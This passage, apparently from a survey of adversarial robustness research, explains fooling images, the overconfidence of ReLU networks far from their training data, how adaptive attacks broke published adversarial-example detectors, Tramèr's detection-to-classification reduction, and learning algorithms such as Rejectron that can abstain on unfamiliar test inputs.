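For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, the theorems show that any classifier with a noticeable share of ordinary errors has errors close to most inputs, however it is defended. If images from two classes lie within 2ε of each other, no classifier can be robust at radius ε on both, whatever the shape of the data. Neither result rules out a robust classifier for photographs at the radii that benchmarks use. Pal and colleagues argue that such a classifier probably exists, since people recognise photographs reliably despite small perturbations, but their theorems give no general way to learn one.

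The theorems also concern only whether errors exist nearby, while an attacker has to find them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, October 2026) makes this distinction in its definitions. It assigns to each input the smallest perturbation that takes it out of its correct region, and treats separately whether a particular attack can follow a path out of that region. Gradient masking, for example, can block the path without moving the errors any farther away.

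## Image classifiers that label noise with high confidence

Most of the theorems on unavoidable errors concern pictures that belong to some class. An image classifier also labels pictures that belong to no class, including static, and often gives those labels a probability close to 1.

### A label for every input

The softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes in the training data, which leaves no probability for "none of these". With ten classes, at least one gets a probability of 0.1 or more, whatever the picture, and the network returns the class with the highest probability.

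Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.99995, and so do logits of −90 and −100. Even if very low logits meant that a picture resembled neither class, the softmax would discard that information.

A classifier gives every possible picture one of its m labels, so each label covers 1/m of all possible pictures on average, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the average is a tenth, although photographs of cats or trucks make up almost none of the possible pictures.

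Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that an image classifier can give static a high probability of belonging to one class, rather than a probability of about 0.1 for each of ten classes. They took networks trained on ImageNet or on handwritten digits and searched for pictures to which the networks gave a chosen label with high probability. They searched by gradient ascent and with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of pictures at random and keeps the ones with the highest probability. The networks labelled some of the resulting pictures with 99.99 per cent confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. A network labelled one of these pictures, which looked like white static, as a lion.

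Nguyen and colleagues called these "fooling images". They are adversarial examples under the wide definition that Goodfellow prefers, but they differ from any photograph by more than the small changes that most defences cover.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost every ReLU network becomes nearly certain of some label far from its data. The proof follows a ray from the origin through a picture x, which means multiplying every pixel value by a growing number α:

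1. Each combination of ReLU states, for which the network is linear, has its own region of the input space. There are finitely many of these regions, and each has flat sides and is convex.
2. A straight line can't leave a convex region and enter it again. The ray therefore crosses each region at most once, and after the last crossing it stays in one region for ever.
3. In that region every logit is a straight-line function of α. The logit with the steepest slope pulls away from the others at a constant rate, so the softmax probability of its label tends to 1.

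The theorem holds under two mild conditions. No two labels may have identical weights in a region, and x must not lie in one of the rare directions where two logits tie for the steepest slope.

A network with one input x and two logits, x and −x, shows the effect. Its probability for the first label is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 1 and over 0.9999 at x = 5. If all the training data lie between −1 and 1, the network's confidence is at most about 88 per cent within that range but almost 100 per cent at x = 5.

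Raising the softmax temperature only moves the problem further out. At a temperature of 100, the same network reaches the same confidence at x = 500. The softmax alone doesn't cause the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps fade, the logits approach zero, and every class gets nearly the same probability.

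Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't follow a ray for ever, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit protects a network. They multiplied random noise images by α until a network was 99.9 per cent confident, which took a median α of 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the values to the permitted range, and the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident about at least 98.7 per cent of the images. With an α of 8.1, about 88 per cent of the values end up at the maximum, so the image is mostly white with scattered coloured dots.

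Classifiers can also assign high confidence to noise without any such scaling. On smoothed noise, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5 per cent, compared with 94.9 per cent on real test photographs. When the researchers used PGD to change each noise value by up to 0.3, the average confidence rose to 100 per cent when rounded.

### Low confidence with and without a guarantee

One remedy is to add noise pictures to the training data and penalise the network for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues found that this reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on new noise to 10 per cent, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but a PGD attack on the noise raised it to 98.5 per cent. When they also ran PGD on the noise during training, as adversarial training does with photographs, the confidence on attacked noise fell to 11.2 per cent. The error rate on ordinary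 test images hardly changed.

The network's average confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of real pictures from a hundred unfamiliar classes, was 76.4 per cent both before and after this training. The theorem also still applied, because the network still consisted of ReLUs. Noise now had to be scaled by a median factor of 45.3, instead of 8.1, before the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent.

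Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee by changing the model. Alongside the classifier, they trained two estimates of how common a picture is, p_in for pictures from the task and p_out for all other pictures. With M classes, the new probability of label y is

(p_in(x) · softmax_y(x) + p_out(x)/M) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)).

This is close to the classifier's own probability where p_in is much larger, and close to 1/M where p_out is much larger. Both estimates are sums of Gaussian bumps, and the bumps in p_out are at least twice as wide as those in p_in. Narrow bumps fade faster than wide ones, so p_out is always much larger far from the data.

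In the example with logits x and −x, let p_in and p_out be Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations 1 and 2. The confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.72 at x = 1, and from over 0.9999 to 0.5001 at x = 5.

The same formula certifies low confidence for a whole ball. Meinke and Hein bound p_in from above by assuming the attacker can move as close to each narrow bump as the ball allows. They bound p_out from below by assuming the attacker has moved directly away from each wide bump. Together, the two bounds limit the confidence everywhere in the ball without a search.

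The test used 200 pictures of random noise for each of five datasets. Around each picture, it used the largest ball in which the certified model's confidence provably stays below 1.1/M, where M is the number of classes, or 11 per cent with ten classes. PGD then attacked nine other methods inside these balls. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine failed for every noise picture, because PGD found a point with higher confidence than the median real test image. The certified model's error rate on ordinary images was 5.8 per cent, against 5.6 per cent for a standard network.

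Hein and colleagues' adversarial noise training did well in this test when Meinke and Hein started it from varied real pictures instead. A version closer to the original, trained on uniform noise and L-infinity changes, failed on 64.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 balls, which have a different shape. As with adversarial training on photographs, the protection didn't carry over to another way of measuring distance.

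The guarantee has several limits:

- Meinke and Hein certified only balls around random noise, which is the easiest kind of unfamiliar picture to recognise.
- The method needs examples of "all other pictures". They used a collection of 80 million small photographs from the web, and a sum of 100 bumps is a crude description of it.
- Some real pictures also get low confidence. The certified model gave 5.29 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11 per cent.
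- Pictures from related classes remain difficult. A random CIFAR-10 picture got a higher confidence than a random CIFAR-100 picture 94.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for a standard network and 95.3 per cent for a method without guarantees.

The model also still labels every picture. Mixing in 1/M lowers the confidence but doesn't change which label has the highest probability, so adversarial examples close to photographs get the same wrong labels as before.

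### The region that belongs to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks confidently label static for the same reason that they misclassify the perturbed panda, even though the panda still looks like an ordinary photograph. If the images that a network confidently classifies as "cat" are spread through most of the cube, some of them will lie close to any photograph of a dog. A defender who cares only about small norm balls around photographs would then have to deal with static too, and the coverage argument would apply inside those balls.

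They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all pictures to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. (A manifold is usually a smooth curve or surface, but this one can have any shape.) They sample this set with a search like PGD, except that the search can leave the small ball around its starting point, as long as pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The search starts from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and raises the logarithm of the class's probability until the probability exceeds 0.9.

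From a million such samples per class, they estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Equal variance in three directions and none in the others gives 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give only 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

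The other measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than twice the first with probability 1/2^d. This happens half the time on a line, but only about once in a thousand cases in ten dimensions. The closer the two distances typically are, the higher the estimated dimension. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the result is only a lower bound when d is large.

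| Classifier | Input values | Participation ratio, sampled pictures | Participation ratio, real images | Neighbour estimate, sampled pictures | Neighbour estimate, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small pictures | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
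| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures whose match with a text prompt scored at least 0.6. The set of pictures matching the nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had dimensions indistinguishable from those for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both prompts look like noise. However, real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description, so the 0.6 threshold excludes ordinary photographs of the thing described.

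### Eighteen networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracies under AutoAttack range from zero to more than 70 per cent. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The researchers found the same trend on ImageNet.

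Samples from even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for real images. The main directions in which the samples varied matched those of real images barely better than chance.

The samples look different when the participation ratio is low. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 per cent, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016, and people can't recognise anything in the samples. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07 per cent, the classes for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of their samples are recognisable as those animals. Gradient ascent produced these samples from noise, whereas on a standard network it produces only more noise.

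### Distance to an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a high dimension should bring a class closer to every picture. They replace the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions of the cube and has no thickness in the others. Its centre is a random point in the cube. The expected squared L2 distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

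(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two random points are D/6 apart in squared distance, or 512 for CIFAR-10. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, nothing reduces this difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a length R of that. If R is at least √(d/6), the second term is zero.

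With 3,072 input values, the first term is about 510 when d = 10 but only 2 when d = 3,060. In the second case, the second term depends heavily on R, because √(3,060/6) is 22.6. If R were 1, the squared distance would still be about 468, so a high dimension brings the set close to other points only if the set is also wide. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine the distance.

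They chose radii between 6 and 30 to match their estimate of the volume of a standard network's perceptual manifold. For an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 directions, they give a squared distance of about 50. Their formula gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Both figures are far below 512, but an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3. With these radii, the model explains the trend but not perturbations as small as those that fool real networks.

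The first term of the formula is exact and the second is an approximation, and both hold only for ellipsoids placed at random. The link between dimension and robustness in real networks is a correlation. Adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise the robustness separately, in which case lowering the dimension by another method would not improve robustness. An experiment could test this by reducing the dimension directly and then measuring robust accuracy.

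### What the samples measure

The dimension estimates also depend on where the search for samples starts. A million noise pictures have a participation ratio of about 3,063 before any gradient step. The standard network's figure is about 3,060, so it mainly reflects the starting noise. It still shows that the search hardly has to change a noise picture before the network confidently assigns it to whichever class the researchers choose.

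With robust networks, the search had to move much further from the noise. The average squared distance reached about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension, more than the 512 between two random pictures. Salvatore and colleagues present this as a second successful prediction, that sets of lower dimension lie further away. But dimension and distance are not independent measurements, because a sample that has hardly moved keeps the high dimension of the noise, while one that has moved a long way can lose it. The distances are also only upper bounds, since gradient ascent may miss a closer point. When the search started from real photographs instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked the earlier ones.

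Strictly, every perceptual manifold of these networks has the full dimension of the cube. The probability changes continuously with the picture, so any picture with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of others that also exceed 0.9. The set of pictures that people recognise as cats also has full dimension, because a cat with faint noise on every pixel is still recognisable as a cat. The dimension estimates therefore describe how a particular collection of samples is spread out, and the comparison is between pictures generated from noise and photographs.

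A high dimension doesn't imply a large volume, either. A cube with sides of 0.01 extends equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, but it fills only 10^−6,144 of the cube of possible pictures. The claim that networks confidently assign exponentially more pictures to a class than people do is plausible, given how easily noise becomes a "cat", but confirming it requires measuring volume. The threshold also matters, because robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent, and a cut-off at 90 per cent would exclude many cat photographs that the network classifies correctly.

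## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A network that labels static as a lion could avoid the mistake by abstaining, which means giving no label at all. Allowing abstention removes the requirement behind the coverage argument, that a model must have a correct answer for every possible picture. The model only has to avoid wrong answers while still labelling most ordinary inputs. Without the second condition, a model could trivially succeed by refusing every input.

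### Ten detectors

By 2017 several groups had turned from labelling adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. They assumed that adversarial examples differ from natural images in some measurable way. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, including Papernot, built one of these detectors. They added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten classes of a digit classifier and trained the network to put adversarial examples there. Against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, it caught 98.5 per cent of strong attacks on digits. But the eleventh class is only one more label, so an attacker who knows about it can search for a picture that gets one of the other ten. This search succeeded every time, and the average L2 size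 of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

If the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with eleven outputs. The first ten are the classifier's logits, and the last is

(1 + D) × the largest of the ten logits,

where D is the detector's own logit, which is positive when it flags the picture. As long as the largest logit is positive, the eleventh output wins exactly when the detector raises the alarm. An ordinary attack on this eleven-class function therefore fools both networks together. It too succeeded every time, with an average perturbation of 2.31.

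Another detector compared the values in the network's last hidden layer with those for training pictures of the same class, and flagged pictures whose values were unusual. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example scored as more typical than the original photograph 80 per cent of the time.

The detector that held up best runs the network 30 times, switching off different random neurons each time, and flags the picture if the predictions vary. It still caught 60 per cent of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced this to the attack's objective, which measured variation in the probabilities rather than the logits, so gradient descent had to work with values of very different sizes. They then averaged a logit-based loss over several fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation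 had to be about five times as large as before, though people still couldn't see it. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten that they didn't break completely.

A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on adversarial examples could catch 70 per cent of attacks only by also flagging 40 per cent of ordinary photographs.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

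The ten failures leave open whether a better detector exists. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone who had one could also build a robust classifier. Call a detector robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every other picture within ε of x, either gives that same label or refuses. Tramèr's classifier uses such a detector to label a possibly altered picture x′:

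1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search the pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′, and the detector is robust on x at distance ε. If the detector labels x′, the label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If it refuses, a complete search of the pictures within ε/2 of x′ will find one that the detector accepts, because x is such a picture. Even if the search finds a different picture first, that picture is at most ε/2 from x′ and therefore within ε of x, so its label is also correct. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε, and it is at least as accurate on clean pictures.

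Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one by choosing the nearest valid message.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting a picture whenever some other picture within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε and the detector gives the result a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the altered picture, including the midpoint between it and x. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. (Tramèr states this for any measure of distance,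 but the proof needs a midpoint, which always exists when the distance comes from a norm.) The new detector rejects clean pictures near a boundary, so its accuracy on clean pictures falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. Wong and Kolter's rule of rejecting every picture without a certificate is a practical version of this detector that uses a provable bound instead of searching for a nearby picture with a different label.

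Nobody can run the search in step 2 exactly for a neural network. If ε/2 is 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10^2,931 pictures to search. The defender has to look for an accepted one by solving a non-convex problem like the attacker's. A gradient search may succeed, but if it fails, the defender doesn't know whether an accepted picture exists and has to guess.

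### What published detectors had claimed

The reduction is still useful for checking claims about detectors. It uses the detector unchanged and needs no more training data, only more computation for each picture. A claim to detect attacks at distance ε therefore implies that a slow classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at ε/2, and researchers know much more about which robust accuracies are believable for classifiers than for detectors.

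Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of at least 75 per cent against L2 perturbations of length 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30 per cent at half that length. Another detector, for handwritten digits, had a claimed accuracy of at least 74 per cent against perturbations of length 8.9. That length is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

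Some of the gaps are smaller. The claims for one ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of 7 per cent, against a best known figure of 5 per cent. But Tramèr's estimates of the implied accuracy are cautious, because he subtracted ordinary errors, false alarms and missed attacks from 100 per cent even where the same picture might fall into more than one of these categories.

Either the results in these twelve papers amounted to an unrecognised breakthrough in robust classification, or the papers' claims were wrong. Tramèr thinks it much more likely that the claims were wrong, since most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. His argument assumes that extra computation alone would not produce a much more robust classifier. This is unproven, but he notes that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100 per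 cent robust accuracy on the training images, which suggests that the limit is data. The reduction doesn't rule out an efficient detector for the artificial task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, on which no efficient algorithm of a broad kind can learn a robust classifier.

Certified defences, whose figures cannot be exaggerated in this way, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33 per cent for the classifier at 8/255 and 32 per cent for the detector at 16/255.

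### When one region means "no answer"

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem on unavoidable errors assumes a classifier that labels every point in the cube of possible pictures. If the classifier can decline to answer in part of the cube, the same argument shows only that a small perturbation moves a picture out of its own class's region. The classifier may then decline to label the perturbed picture instead of giving it a wrong label.

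Tramèr's reduction limits what a classifier gains by refusing to answer. If the pictures of a class are spread evenly over the cube, the theorem implies that any classifier without refusals fails on at least 99.3 per cent of them at an L2 distance of 1 (for every class except perhaps one). The reduction turns a detector that is robust at distance 2 into a classifier that is robust at distance 1 on the same pictures. The detector must therefore also fail on at least 99.3 per cent of them at distance 2, if refusing a clean picture counts as a failure. The option to refuse doubles the distance at which the theorem guarantees failure, but doesn't remove the guarantee. For photographs the theorem guarantees little in either case, because they are far from evenly spread.

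### Learning with arbitrary test inputs

All of these results concern an attacker who makes only small changes to an ordinary picture. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) removed that restriction in *Beyond Perturbations*. They note that spammers may put a large coloured rectangle over an explicit picture to get it past a filter, without trying to hide the change. An honest user can also send a system something unfamiliar, such as a lung scan showing COVID-19 when the system was trained on scans made before 2019.

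They call their setting PQ learning, after the distribution P of the training inputs and the distribution Q of the test inputs. Q can be anything, including one that an attacker has chosen. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and refuses everything outside S. The learner succeeds if

(share of Q that lies in S and gets a wrong label) + (share of P that lies outside S) ≤ ε

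with high probability. The same unknown function f must supply the correct labels for both distributions, and the main results assume that f belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension.

The classifier must be able to refuse because the training data may not show how to label some inputs. If the training distribution P always produces the same picture, no learner can know the labels of other pictures. The learner also needs the unlabelled test inputs, because if it fixes S, the set of inputs it will answer, in advance, an attacker who finds a single error inside S can keep sending that input. A learner that sees the test inputs before choosing S can detect that an unusual number of them lie in one place.

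Suppose that inputs are points on a line, and that the correct label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. If the training data include positive examples, the learner is uncertain only in the two gaps between the outermost positives and the nearest negatives. It can decline to classify inputs in those gaps and make no errors.

If all the training examples are negative, the interval contains none of them, so it lies within a single gap between neighbouring examples, but the learner can't tell which. The learner counts the test inputs in each gap, declines to answer in any gap with more than k, and answers "negative" everywhere else. It therefore makes at most k errors.

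With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, at most 1 per cent of the test inputs get a wrong label. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs each, so the learner refuses in less than 1 per cent of the gaps. If these gaps have typical widths, about 1 per cent of new ordinary inputs fall into them. If the attacker picks the widest gaps, the share is between 5 and 6 per cent. A smaller k would mean fewer errors but more refusals. Setting k near √n balances the two and makes both rates about 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

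### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to every class of finite VC dimension with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among all classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
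4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, now and in future, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm has no access to the true function f, but f is one of the candidates in step 2 because it agrees with all the training labels. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, not counting those refused, f would disagree with h on those same inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped. So when it stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε.

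The algorithm refuses more than a share ε of the test inputs in each round, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The set S therefore depends on at most about 1/ε classifiers. Because S is this simple and contains every training example, standard learning theory implies that it also contains most new inputs from P. Ignoring logarithms, the share it leaves out is at most around d/(nε), where d is the VC dimension. Choosing ε near √(d/n) makes the limits on errors and refusals equal.

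Ordinary learning, where the test inputs come from P, has an error rate of about d/n when some classifier in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that PQ learning cannot match this in general. For some classes and distributions, every learner's expected errors and refusals total at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. Halving the total therefore takes four times as many labelled examples, while ordinary learning needs twice as many.

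The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the training data, f, h and the algorithm, and who can replace any number of the ordinary inputs in a batch. If d is 10 and there are a million training examples and a million test inputs, the theorem limits wrong labels and refusals of unaltered inputs to about 2 per cent of the batch each. If d is a million, the same limit requires about 200 billion training examples and 200 billion test inputs.

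### Copied letters and capital letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters and prepared two test sets. Half of each set consisted of ordinary lower-case letters. For the rest of the first set, an attacker took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, slightly changing a single pixel in each. The rest of the second set consisted of capitals.

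The simplified method trains another model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and rejects any input that clearly looks like a test input. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the inputs it accepted from either test set. Training this additional model requires no labels, so the method also works with more than two classes.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a leading method that can also refuse to answer. Its error rate was 0.81 per cent on the letters it accepted from the set with capitals. The paper reports an error rate of 76.78 per cent for the copied errors. This figure probably refers to the copies alone, since it is too high for a set in which half of the letters are ordinary. SelectiveNet could not detect the repetition because it learns when to refuse from the training distribution alone.

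The experiment illustrates the theory but is an easy test of it, because three thousand near-copies of one picture are simple to tell apart from natural handwriting. An attacker with many different inputs that the classifier gets wrong could make the task much harder.

### The price of the guarantee

PQ learning limits refusals on ordinary inputs, but it can't put a fixed limit on refusals of the inputs that actually arrive. The general bound is

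refusals on Q ≤ refusals on P + distance between P and Q,

where the distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the learner refuses 2 per cent of ordinary inputs and the attacker replaces 30 per cent of a batch, it may refuse up to 32 per cent. If every input comes from the attacker, it may refuse them all. An attacker who cannot obtain wrong labels can therefore still stop the system from giving answers, and small perturbations of ordinary pictures may be enough for this.

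The test inputs must also arrive in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter for offensive images could label pictures immediately and run the algorithm every night to flag suspicious ones for inspection. A nightly check doesn't help a system whose answers have immediate consequences. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the algorithm where the training data leave out a group of people, because it could decline to answer for that group more often than for others.

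An error rate of 2 per cent on a batch of a million inputs still means 20,000 wrong labels, which is too many if the attacker needs only one success. How low errors and refusals can be kept also depends on whether some classifier in the class is always right. If the best one is wrong on 1 per cent of both distributions, no algorithm can in general keep both errors and refusals below about 3.5 per cent.

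These conditions explain why the result doesn't conflict with Tramèr's reduction. His detector has to be fixed before the attacker chooses a perturbation, and it fails on a picture if any perturbation within ε gets a wrong label. Rejectron computes its accepted set S from the batch, and guarantees only that few inputs in that batch get wrong labels. S may contain many inputs outside the batch that would get wrong labels. Tramèr's classifier could find one of these when it searches and return the wrong label, so a successful PQ learner doesn't yield a robust classifier.

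### A fixed cost for each refusal

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoided the slower √(d/n) rate by measuring success differently. An error costs 1 and a refusal costs a fixed smaller amount α, and only refusals of inputs in the test batch count. The learner decides what to refuse by minimising the highest cost it could incur under any classifier in the class that agrees with the training data. It can calculate this without knowing P, Q or f. The expected cost per test input is at most

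α × (distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The second term is the ordinary d/n rate, up to a logarithm. In the hidden-interval example, if the 10,000 test inputs come from the same distribution as the 10,000 training examples, the fullest gap typically holds about 13 test inputs. The learner can therefore calculate that answering everywhere risks at most about 13 errors, or 0.13 per cent, compared with the limit of 1 per cent at k = 100.

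A similar bound holds against an attacker who alters part of the batch. If the attacker replaces a tenth of the inputs and a refusal counts as a tenth of an error, the first term is 0.01. With d = 10 and a million inputs of each kind, the rest adds about 0.0004. The guarantee is therefore nearly as good as refusing exactly the inputs the attacker replaced. Kalai and Kanade show that their guarantees imply bounds like those of PQ learning, but PQ learning's guarantees do not imply theirs. The lower bound of √(d/n) still holds, because it concerns refusals of ordinary inputs whether or not any arrive.

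### Making the algorithms fast

Rejectron and the classification method of Kalai and Kanade both call a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, including the artificial datasets they construct. Rejectron's dataset contains each training example many times with h's label and each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label. Finding the best classifier is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of classifiers. Ordinary neural network training can replace the procedure, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

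*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reports that every earlier PQ algorithm had a running time exponential in some power of the number of input values, even for linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs. The paper's own algorithm avoids this by relying on the known shape of the training distribution. Over a Gaussian, the average of a squared polynomial has a known value, and the algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs. The difference must come from test inputs where the polynomial is very large. Nearly all inputs in that region are outliers, so the algorithm can refuse the whole region while refusing few ordinary inputs. It then repeats the search.

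For linear classifiers with D input values, the running time is D raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), which is polynomial in D for a fixed error rate ε. Goel and colleagues also study a weaker setting in which the learner may reject a whole test set if its distribution has shifted. Earlier algorithms for that setting could reject everything because of a tiny shift, but theirs tolerates a shift of about the size of the permitted error.

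*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) extended fast PQ learning to further classes, including DNF formulas. A DNF formula consists of several lists of conditions and is true when every condition in at least one list holds. For a formula with s lists over D true-or-false inputs, the exponent of D in the running time falls from about √s to about (log s)² if the training inputs are uniformly random.

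Their algorithm uses the classifier it has learned to decide which test inputs to refuse. It compares polynomial averages between the training and test inputs, separately for those the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. A classifier that answers 1 for positive inputs then does so for half of the training inputs and all of the test inputs, so making the averages match would mean refusing many ordinary inputs. The algorithm therefore requires only that each test average be at most a fixed multiple of the corresponding training average, and refuses regions where it is larger.

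Both sets of results require a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniform one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that without such an assumption, PQ learning even a single list of conditions is as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, which most experts believe is intractable. Photographs don't follow any of these distributions, so no efficient algorithm with a PQ guarantee is yet known for the image classifiers that attackers target.

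### Knowing when to stop

Refusal has a different meaning for a system that takes a sequence of actions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to imitation, where a learner copies an expert's decisions. The learner is given the expert's situations and actions in one environment, but only the situations in another. For example, a driving system might have full records from one city and only dashboard videos from another.

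Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that agrees with all the recorded actions and compares it at every step with a small set of "validators", other policies that also agree with the records. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. A small set is enough because of symmetry. If we draw K validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution, all K + 1 are interchangeable, so the chance that the further policy disagrees with the followed policy before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). Goel, Pei and Wang then use game theory to get a distribution of validators that works against every policy consistent with the records, including the expert's.

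Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would need a number of recorded runs proportional to H². For deterministic policies, the number SeqRejectron needs doesn't grow with H as long as the total cost of a run stays bounded. The guarantee counts only costs before the system stops, so it suits a car that can pull over safely but not one that must stop in the middle of a junction.

### Recognising the unfamiliar in advance

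Many systems have to recognise an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those from the training distribution, as soon as it arrives, without waiting for a batch of test inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that in several settings a learner cannot acquire this ability from training-distribution data alone.

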